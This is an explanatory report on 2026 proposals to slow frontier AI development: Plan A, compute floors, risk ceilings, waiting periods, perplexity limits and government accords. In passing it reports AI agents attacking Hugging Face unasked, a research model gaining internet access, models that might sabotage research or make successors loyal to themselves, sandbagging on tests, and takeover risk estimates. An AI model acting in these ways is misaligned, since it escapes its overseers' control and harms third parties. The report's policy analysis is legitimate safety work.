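AI 2040 Plan A depends on the American government deciding that it cannot control AI while the race continues. In the scenario, the government reaches this conclusion because of several shocks like the release of Claude Mythos, and AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. China has to want a deal too. Plan A argues that it would, because it shares many American fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

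Some critics doubt that the two countries could agree on terms. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the view that China might accept equality in AI but never a permanent American lead, while the United States would insist on keeping one. He replies that agreements often look impossible until a crisis makes the alternative worse. He also notes that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A, since its drawbacks are justified only if the danger is near.

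The technical work has to start well before the signing. Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to get ready, so a government that wanted to use it in 2030 would have to begin by 2028 or 2029. The equipment could be ready much sooner than chips that monitor themselves, which Ansari estimates for 2031 to 2034, because Plan A would add it to existing data centers. It would let them run finished models but not train new ones. Both countries would also need auditors whom the other side trusts and lists of their own chips.

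### Why not stop for longer?

Under Plan S, as under MIRI's draft, nearly all frontier development would stop for years or decades. Alexander gives three main reasons for moving faster. First, agreements collapse. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Second, a country could use hidden chips to build dangerous AI, which the AI Futures Project thinks would take more than a decade. Third, as algorithms and chips improve, dangerous AI will eventually need so little hardware that nobody can monitor it.

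A full halt is therefore better than Plan A if the deal is stable and the stronger AI systems of the early 2030s would help little with safety, and Plan A is better in the opposite case. The AI Futures Project regards Plan S as a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

Replying to readers of Mowshowitz's survey, the project estimated a chance of around 50 percent that the deal in Plan A, its preferred plan, would dissolve or seriously degrade before 2040. It put the chance that a hidden project would reach top-expert AI undetected by then at around 10 percent. If these risks are independent, Plan A has only about a 45 percent chance of avoiding both, even after both governments have adopted it. The deal's collapse need not be catastrophic if the governments have used the time well and destroyed the chips. But if a deal has even odds of failing within about a decade, governments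 should be wary of any plan that is safe only if the deal lasts.

### Efficient algorithms, vague papers and concentrated power

The most sustained objection to Plan A is that it regulates large computers but not research ideas. One reader argued that open research would probably lead someone to publish an algorithm efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware, at which point inspections would no longer work. He would restrict advanced research to people with security clearances, make sharing it a serious crime, and have China and the United States place officials in each other's laboratories.

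Kokotajlo replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, though he was open to them if there were the political will. Another reader pointed out a weakness in the alternative. If only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it in secret, and the deal would depend on both being too frightened to try. The AI Futures Project thinks such breakthroughs are rare, because people have long thought about brain-like designs without success.

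One of the plan's defenders estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing. Scher found that many innovations came from experiments on just a few chips, which suggests that the dependence is weaker. Both could be true if the discoveries from small experiments are useful only in large training runs, which Plan A would monitor. The loss of commercial secrecy may also discourage research less than Plan A intends. Google voluntarily published the transformer design in 2017, and its rivals built their businesses on it.

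**Rules that are hard to check.** A company could obey the letter of the publication rule and still hide an advance. One critic imagined an Indian company whose paper on a training dataset is too general for anyone to reproduce. Users notice that its model seems smarter, but the benchmarks don't show it, and the American regulator has to decide whether to accuse India of cheating while it answers dozens of weaker complaints. In Plan A's own scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning on the job. Everyone sees the result at once, because research is public, and governments argue about whether to allow more of it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destroying the data centers. Plan A could borrow the milder steps in MIRI's draft.

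Plan A would concentrate power by putting nearly all advanced chips under the supervision of the US and Chinese governments. Other countries would share in the benefits, but as observers with little real say. Plan A argues, much as MIRI does, that an uncontrolled race would concentrate power far more. That is a good reply to anyone who prefers the race, but a weaker one to a country such as India, whose companies could read all the research while the two governments decided how capable India's AI might become. In 2040, AI systems would also take final control of weapons such as nuclear missiles, to prevent coups and wars. A mistake about whether to trust those systems might be impossible to reverse.

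### Four rules for the United States alone

In August the AI Futures Project turned to what one government could do. Its *How to pace the US frontier* came out a week after the employees' letter and took less than a week to write. The paper presents four options as tentative ideas to start a discussion.

The authors think the United States could slow down alone for a while without losing its lead. They put that lead over China at four to eight months, but estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of its progress comes from copying their models and algorithms. If American companies slowed down, China would have less to copy, and the companies could use the time to protect their models from spies. If China came close anyway, the United States could speed up again.

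The team is confident that strict pacing should begin by the time the "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates software engineering, arrives. In August, team members' median estimates for its arrival ranged from 2027 to 2030. Some members would have started strict pacing immediately.

Under a **temporary stop**, companies could not improve their frontier models, including the ones they use internally. The simplest way to enforce this is to make them use all their computing power to answer customers' requests, which keeps them earning money but leaves no computing power for training. This is proposed as a stopgap that would need almost no preparation. A company could partly get around it by building up data for later training, and its staff could still find ways to run models more efficiently.

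**Compute floors.** Companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making AI more capable. Regulators can seldom tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish the code and results of all work counted toward the 25 percent, with a few approved exceptions. A company that did capability research there would pay for it and share it with every competitor. The proposal is to start with a safety floor of about 5 percent while working out what companies should publish, since too much openness might discourage experiments on the latest models.

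The 70 percent floor has a loophole too, because a friendly customer could use the model to generate training data and sell the data back to the company. Companies would therefore have to stop buying AI-generated data and stop training on their customers' conversations.

**Older models for AI research.** Companies could use an AI model in their research only if they had finished training it at least nine months before. This is a much longer version of the waiting period that Anthropic has adopted. The rule would give the public each new model before the model could help design its successor, and it would delay the moment when an AI could sabotage the research or make the next model loyal to itself. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development might accept the rule, because if they are right, companies would lose little by following it. Auditors would have to look at what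 the models were doing and decide whether it was AI research. Exemptions for testing and safety work would be useful, but a company could disguise ordinary research as either.

**A risk ceiling** would limit the estimated chance that a company causes a catastrophe in a coming period. Several outside assessors with an employee's access would each estimate that chance. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require each company to stay below the limit. Companies could do this in whatever way worked best, for example with a less efficient but safer design. However, they could also press the assessors for lower estimates.

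The paper says the government could impose some form of pacing right away. That is easier technically than legally. The paper acknowledges that some of the options may need an act of Congress, and LawAI concluded the same about any full licensing system.

### How much delay each rule would buy

Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), published in November, models these options. It starts from the AI Futures Project's assumption that, at full speed, companies would need 18 months to get from the Automated Coder to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, the speed of research rises with the square root of the computing power devoted to it, and increases tenfold over the period because better AI does better research. A company's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, the company uses half of that power for capability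 research, 5 percent for safety and the rest to serve customers.

Gan adjusts the rules so that each causes exactly a year of delay. The floors then leave 7.7 percent of compute for capability research, and the rule on older models sets a lag of 21 months instead of nine. The table applies the same equations to the AI Futures Project's own examples.

| Rule, starting at the Automated Coder | How auditors would enforce it | Main loophole | Delay to top-expert AI |
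|---|---|---|---|
| A 12-month stop, with all compute serving customers | Check that chips do nothing else | Storing up data for later training | About 5 months |
| Floors of 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research | Check the shares and what companies publish | Buying back data that customers generated | About 10 months |
| AI research only with models at least nine months old | Review what models do inside the company | Disguising research as an exempt use | About 7½ months |
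| A ceiling on monthly risk | Estimate each company's risk in advance | Pressure on the assessors | As long as safety requires |

The stop delays AI research by less than half the stop's length because companies keep getting new chips. A company's computing power quadruples during the year, so its research restarts at twice the speed. To make the delay longer, a government would also have to limit new chips or keep some restrictions after the stop.

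The figure for the floors assumes that 10 percent of compute goes to capability research in practice. The AI Futures Project made this allowance in its modeling because companies will also learn something about capability from published safety research. If they did not, and the true share were 5 percent, the delay would be about 15 months.

A month of delay is also worth more if it comes later, when the risk is higher and better AI is available to help with safety research. The AI Futures Project found that the rule on older models allows faster progress than the floors at first and slower progress later. Gan's equations give the same pattern. About eight of the ten months of delay from the floors come in the first quarter of the capability range, when AI is least dangerous, compared with fewer than three of the seven and a half months from the nine-month rule.

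### Where a ceiling of 1 percent a month comes from

The AI Futures Project suggests limiting each company to about 1 percent existential risk per month. As an example, it assumes a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover if three American companies go from the Automated Coder to top-expert AI at full speed. It supposes that the limit could reduce this chance to around 40 percent without the United States losing its lead over China.

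A 40 percent risk leaves a 60 percent chance of avoiding a takeover. Suppose each of three companies adds the same risk, *p*, every month for 18 months. That makes 54 company-months, so (1 − *p*)^54 has to equal 0.6, and *p* is about 0.94 percent, which rounds to the suggested 1 percent.

But the ceiling is supposed to slow the companies down. If it added a year, there would be 90 company-months, and *p* would have to be about 0.57 percent. Three companies that each ran a 1 percent risk every month for 30 months would have about a 60 percent chance of causing a takeover. In practice the monthly risk would vary, because early models are less dangerous, so the authors would set the maximum above the average. The total risk therefore depends on both the ceiling and how many months each company spends close to it.

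The paper calls this limit "enormously high". By comparison, the US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The paper bases the limit on what the United States could achieve without losing its lead, and does not consider that level of danger acceptable. Under an international deal, the limit could be much lower.

### Why start with compute limits?

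The AI Futures Project thinks a well-run risk ceiling would be the best of the four because it acts on the danger directly, though it puts the ceiling last in its suggested order. If a company caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, the floors would only keep the work slow, while a ceiling would press the company to withdraw the model until it had fixed the problem. Under a ceiling, a company with strong evidence of safety could also move faster and use the better AI for safety research.

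These rules require somebody to measure the risk. METR's existing report on the companies contains no numerical estimates of risk, so assessors would have to develop a method while AI was changing faster than ever. A government could also use an assessor's judgment of a safety case to punish a company it disliked, and nobody could prove bias. A company's compute shares are much less a matter of judgment, so if an official took a bribe to overlook a violation, an auditor could show that the violation had occurred. A limit on monthly risk may also do little for safety research that takes years to produce results.

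These are strong reasons for a government that had to act in 2026 to limit research compute first and train assessors in the meantime. The authors recommend trying out a safety floor of 5 to 20 percent immediately. They would also let auditors measure the models' abilities regularly and tighten the compute limits if progress were too fast. Some companies might train their models to do badly on those tests, but the authors expect auditors to catch this by giving the models extra training on the tested tasks and reviewing the companies' research.

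### A limit on risk or a limit on delay

Compute limits fix how long development takes but leave the risk uncertain, and a risk ceiling does the reverse. Gan asks when a regulator could promise both a maximum monthly risk and a maximum delay of 12 months, the time China would need to catch up. The answer depends on how quickly safety research makes AI safer, which nobody has measured.

In the AI Futures Project's example, a year's pause at the start would reduce the risk of takeover from 75 to 40 percent. Gan infers that a month of safety research at the usual 5 percent of compute would then have to remove 8.3 percent of all later danger, and a year of it about 64 percent.

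Three quarters of the danger in this scenario falls in the last three months of an 18-month race. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers have to halve the danger 5.8 times. If a company moved all its compute into safety research, 20 times the usual share, it would learn only 2.7 times as fast, because some learning needs no dedicated compute and the rest has diminishing returns. At that rate, each halving takes 2.9 months, and all 5.8 take at least 17.2 months.

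The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. The minimum is 17.2 months if safety research is as productive as Gan infers, but 34.4 months if it is half as productive. The break-even point is 57 percent of the inferred productivity (17.2 divided by 30). Below that, no rule can satisfy both promises.

Gan's ceiling works out to about 1.6 percent per company per month. Using the AI Futures Project's figure of 1 percent instead would raise the minimum to about 19 months, and safety research would have to be at least 64 percent as productive as the inferred figure.

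These are lower limits, since they leave no compute for building the final model. Gan also describes a policy that would be feasible, at least in the model. The company puts all its compute into safety research for the first year, then follows the 18-month development path it would have taken at full speed. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only 12.5 percent of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan infers, meaning that a year of it at the usual share removes at least half of later danger. At exactly that level, the total risk is about 8 percent.

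Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose about 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. If safety research were as productive as Gan infers, seven and a half months of learning would be enough, and the loss would be about 4 percent. Few AI companies could survive 30 months without revenue unless the government paid them, so the floors, which reserve 70 percent of compute for customers, are much easier to implement.

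The AI Futures Project's first option, the stop, looks weakest here. If all compute served customers for a year, companies would learn about safety only by studying the models they had already released. In Gan's model, that research would remove about 40 percent of later danger, compared with nearly 90 percent if companies also spent their usual capability research compute on safety. A government with time to set up audits would do better to redirect the compute.

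The model assumes that companies obey the rules, that a regulator can observe the monthly risk and that the danger ends once top-expert AI arrives. Most of its numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and other forecasters put the risk of takeover much lower. Gan shows that a lower risk doesn't change the break-even figures if the ceiling falls in proportion. If the whole race carried a 5 percent risk, a ceiling of 1 percent a month would be easy to meet and would do very little.

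A country that slows down alone has only until its rival catches up. If safety research proved unproductive, a strict risk ceiling would use up the country's lead, and the government would then have to abandon the ceiling or let China pass. With compute limits, the government would at least know in advance how much of the lead it was giving up. Under a treaty, the delay could grow without giving any country the lead, so a risk ceiling makes more sense. The countries would also have years to train people to judge the risk.

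## September to December 2026: company heads endorse slowing down, and governments answer

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and by that evening Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis had endorsed it. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had been the only chief executive of a major developer among the first twenty signatories of the employees' letter.

In January he had called substantially slowing AI untenable, and in June he had asked for a government power to block the release of dangerous models. He now wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly.

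### Three steps, and the time they could buy

Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. His second was that in July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He feared that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

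He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Studying them for signs of danger would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models, as Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had expected when he argued for a later pause. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of work on alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend, could greatly reduce the risk.

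His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders roughly an employee's access. They check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help judge how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
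3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to bring in evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. They would track how much of Anthropic's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. An auditor would need the last figure to enforce the AI Futures Project's proposed caps on research computing.

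Outside access has already produced a useful estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing. METR reviewed the company's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that it was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Rivals could not have learned this on their own because they can see a model only once it is released.

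China limits how far the second step can go. Amodei wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their companies' lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead and create a serious security risk. He estimates that the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. He hopes to gain a year or two for safety research, so even if American companies used their whole lead, they would reach only the low end of that range. Gaining the rest would require an agreement with China, which he considers the hardest step to achieve.

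Amodei would also protect the lead with export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, names MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security as bills that he supports for this purpose. Slower Chinese progress would give American companies more time, but it might make China less willing to negotiate.

### What the other company heads endorsed

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how Musk, Altman and Hassabis responded to the essay. An hour after it appeared, Musk quoted it and wrote "Dario is right." He had signed the 2023 open letter, but his company, now called SpaceXAI, had stayed out of later appeals by the industry. Altman followed at 12:30 p.m. with "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to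 do and could do it better as a private company. At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but that "the details need working through".

None of the three posts included a date, a limit or a training run that the company would give up, so they meet even fewer of the requirements for a pledge than the demand Stop The AI Race made in March. But they show that the heads of four competing companies will now say publicly that AI is advancing too fast. That information has some value in a stag hunt, where each side will stop if it trusts the other to stop.

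In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objected to who was making the proposal. Anthropic was winning the competition, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to tell investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Amodei would presumably reply that he wants governments to make evaluators compulsory for everyone. Until governments do, Anthropic chooses its own evaluators and decides how to respond to their findings.

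### A dare and a lawsuit

David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, spent that Saturday arguing that a slowdown would let America's adversaries catch up. Late that night he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Berkowitz quotes him as writing that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

A company that expects AI agents to be able to seize the internet within a year should be willing to do something about its own agents without a law. The usual objection, that stopping alone only helps rivals, is a weaker excuse for avoiding a short pause than a long one, as Irving argued in his reply to Scott Alexander. But Sacks's two arguments do not fit together well, because if slowing down mainly helps China, the United States should not want its companies to do it voluntarily either. The dare tests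 whether the companies are sincere but provides little evidence about whether they are right.

Companies that agree to slow down together also risk breaking antitrust law. On September 18, people who paid for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the four leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

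Three Supreme Court decisions suggest where the line is:

- In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the court ruled that it is not enough to show that competitors behaved alike. The people suing must also present facts suggesting that the competitors agreed to do so.
- In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would endanger the public. The court rejected safety as a justification for restricting competition.
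- In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), it held that competitors may campaign together for a law, even one that would reduce competition.

By these standards, four executives who praise an essay and ask Congress to act face fairly low legal risk. They would face more if they privately agreed to delay their next models until March, even to prevent a catastrophe. A pledge detailed enough for rivals to check would also be the clearest evidence of such an agreement.

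Congress could solve the problem with an exemption. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption drafted too broadly could protect companies that slowed down to save money or keep prices high. Guidance is quicker to issue and easier to withdraw. Companies can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it intends to sue, but the department's answer does not stop private citizens from suing, as some did in September.

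A law that orders every company to slow down avoids the difficulty, because the companies would not need to agree on anything.

### Five principles for a law

Amodei outlined such a law on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. By then Anthropic had sold shares to the public, raising $81 billion, and Democrats had won both houses of Congress. He proposed five principles:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the risks each time it started training a new frontier model or using one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
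2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or private organizations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a model's release, its internal use or its training if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future models. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
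5. **Pacing the frontier.** An agency would stop companies from training or deploying models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The second and fifth principles go well beyond what Anthropic proposed in June, when neither its framework nor OpenAI's would have let an official stop a training run. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the combination close to a license to train. It is still weaker than ControlAI's training license, because a company could presumably begin unless the agency objected, whereas ControlAI would make the company prove its case first.

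Amodei again rejected a pause, for the reasons given earlier, and added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He did not say what evidence would persuade the company. But the fifth principle would let an agency stop every company if it decided that none had good enough safeguards for the next level of capability, which would amount to a pause, at least in the United States.

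Whether it would ever happen depends on the agency's judgment. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The unpublished order that took his company's models offline in June was arguably one of these. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgments while the science of measuring AI risk is so poor. He still supports the power to block, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

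In September, Amodei had also suggested limiting the computing power that companies use for capability research. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, while a compute limit slows careful and careless companies equally. The AI Futures Project prefers to start with limits on compute, which auditors can already measure. Parekh points out that the choice also affects chip investors, because a compute limit, unlike a capability threshold, would directly reduce demand for Nvidia's products.

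Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that complied with the federal law could still be sued for harm it caused through carelessness. He thinks a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). This is relevant to the problem Khan identified in OpenAI's blueprint, that Congress would override state laws before a competent federal agency exists.

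Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on both points but disagrees with the essay's premise that companies can make the risks very small by making the right choices. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which the company adopts good practices that win it recruits and customers, so its competitors copy them. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate for superintelligence. If he is right, spreading them to every company does not justify bringing superintelligence closer.

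### What the waiting period and the training delay achieve

Anthropic adopted weaker versions of some of these rules itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future models. It also postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the finished weights from theft and to work on alignment. The company said no incident had caused the delay, and that it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

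*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) lists other changes. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

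A waiting period works by making companies build each model with help from older, less capable ones. Suppose a company finishes a stronger model every 90 days. With a 14-day wait, the newest model can help with research for 76 of the 90 days before its successor is ready. With a 90-day wait, the newest model cannot help build its successor, so the company has to rely on the previous model.

The same wait has more effect as development speeds up. If AI helped the company finish a new model every 30 days, a 14-day wait would leave the newest model only 16 days to help build the next one. With a 90-day wait, the company would build each model with the help of one four generations older, instead of its immediate predecessor.

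The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time each measure would gain. Its model tracks when AI will fully automate AI research and when, later, it will be able to do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3½ to 5 months |
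| One six-week delay in starting training | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous abilities generally | |

These are medians from a wide range of possible results. In the model, each day of waiting pushes the first milestone back by about a day and the second by nearly two. A six-week training delay has much less effect because Anthropic's staff can keep improving algorithms, running experiments and preparing data. The training run that starts in January may therefore be better than the one they would have started in November. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of this delay.

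Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial in a race", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may erase much of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI while barely changing when somebody builds dangerous AI, which is the standard difficulty with a unilateral pause. It had no obvious immediate financial cost. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, though other factors, including other news in his essay, may have contributed.

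The 60- to 90-day rule would fit within the American lead as Amodei describes it. If China's progress does not change, subtracting 3½ to 5 months from a lead of 6 to 12 months leaves 1 to 8½ months. Lifland welcomes the rule but wants a longer wait.

His estimate also assumes the wait would apply to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could therefore release a series of upgrades, each too small to trigger the wait, and start using each one for research the same day. To prevent this, the agency would have to compare each model with the last one that completed its wait, not with its immediate predecessor.

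### OpenAI's limits on how smart AI may become

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues that companies should keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes the proposal's two principles: there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes, and developers should have to demonstrate "that sufficient safeguards are in place" before passing each successive threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

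This resembles the if-then commitments of 2023 and 2024, except that OpenAI suggests using a single general measure, perplexity, instead of tests for particular dangers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed this measure earlier in November.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model is trained on enormous amounts of text to predict each next word (strictly, each next token, which may be part of a word). Suppose it gives the correct words in a three-word phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its "loss" on each word is the number of times you must halve 1 to reach that probability, so the losses are 1, 2 and 3, and their average is 2. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average loss, so here it is 2² = 4. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four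 equally likely words.

Limits based on perplexity have an important advantage over limits based on FLOP. Perplexity measures the result, so a perplexity limit does not loosen as algorithms improve. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) made this point and added that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from efficiency. The employee was less sure that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing.

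Pachocki published OpenAI's figures back to GPT-3.5, even though they show competitors where the company stands. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own figures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) summarizes the idea, which is that each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. It would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Each company could make that commitment individually, which should reduce the antitrust risk, though publicly matching a rival's limits might still attract a lawsuit.

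Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit:

- **It misses much of what makes models capable.** After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. This stage teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems, and perplexity does not measure it at all. Nor does it measure the extra computing that models such as o1 use to answer each question.
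- **It is easy to game.** A developer that wanted to stay above a perplexity limit could, for instance, train on less of the kind of text that appears in the test and more of what it needs for AI research. Its model would then look weaker than it was.
- **It would push companies toward reinforcement learning.** If a limit covers only the first stage of training, companies will put more effort into the second. That stage may also be the riskier one to expand, since a model that learns from rewards can learn to cheat for them.

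These are serious objections to using perplexity alone, which Pachocki did not propose. They are weaker against a limit that combines perplexity with tests of finished models. But the other measurements would then have to detect everything that perplexity misses, and there is no agreed way to measure several of the worst dangers. Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures, and during the exchange the two companies at least disclosed figures they had kept secret.

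OpenAI's proposal doesn't say who decides when safeguards are sufficient. Downes called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That would be too harsh if someone independent made the decision, because an evolving limit can still hold for years. Parekh notes that the proposal includes no role for government, no waiting period and no enforcement, whereas Amodei wants an agency that can stop a training run. A company that crossed OpenAI's limit before safeguards were sufficient would suffer only embarrassment, as under the Seoul commitments of 2024.

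### OpenAI's halts without a backstop

By then, OpenAI had twice stopped some of its own work, providing examples of a company enforcing such limits on itself. On August 18, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

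OpenAI changed how it works before restarting. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and the company's strongest models continually test whether anything could get out. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, and it now reviews each model before it moves from research to staff use and again before release.

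These halts interrupted valuable work, and they are better evidence of restraint than any of the September posts. They also meet part of Sacks's dare, since OpenAI did not wait for a law. But a competitor with the same fault in its systems could have carried on for those eleven days.

A regulatory backstop, meaning a government power that binds every company if voluntary restraint fails, would matter most in a long halt, which has not yet occurred. Both halts so far followed a visible failure and ended within about two weeks, once engineers had improved the containment. If a company found that its models had learned to deceive it and nobody knew how to fix them, it might need to stop for a year. Its managers would have to justify the lost revenue to investors while competitors overtook them. The 35-second switch would still work, but nobody outside OpenAI could order the company to use it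 or to stay halted afterwards.

### What governments did

The American government's main answer was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed at the end of September. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia as the companies at the meeting. They agreed to four layers of oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says the accord covers internal controls, audits and supervision by company boards. Amodei saw it as encouraging the whole industry to take steps like his embedded evaluators.

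The accord is voluntary, so it cannot force a company to stop work. Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules. If an auditor found that a model was dangerous, the company's board would still decide what to do. The White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. Mandatory audits would be more useful, but they would serve as a backstop only if they came with a penalty or a power to stop the work.

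Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go much further by forcing a pause and making the most advanced AI illegal. Such a law could stop American companies, which none of the voluntary agreements can do. Its prospects improved a little in November, when voters gave Democrats control of Congress from January 2027. Senate Democrats were also preparing comprehensive AI legislation. But any bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto, and he had already ruled out slowing AI development. Berkowitz suggests that the companies endorsed a milder slowdown partly because of the prospect of something like Sanders's plan.

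Two international efforts in November were broader but no stronger. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the signatories committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and it gives nobody the power to stop a model. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

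Two weeks later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His appeal has no legal force, but it sets a date by which governments can be held to account, although a year is very short for a treaty. A framework that included a halt would also need the inspectors and chip registers that MIRI's draft describes, and either the United States or China could refuse to take part.

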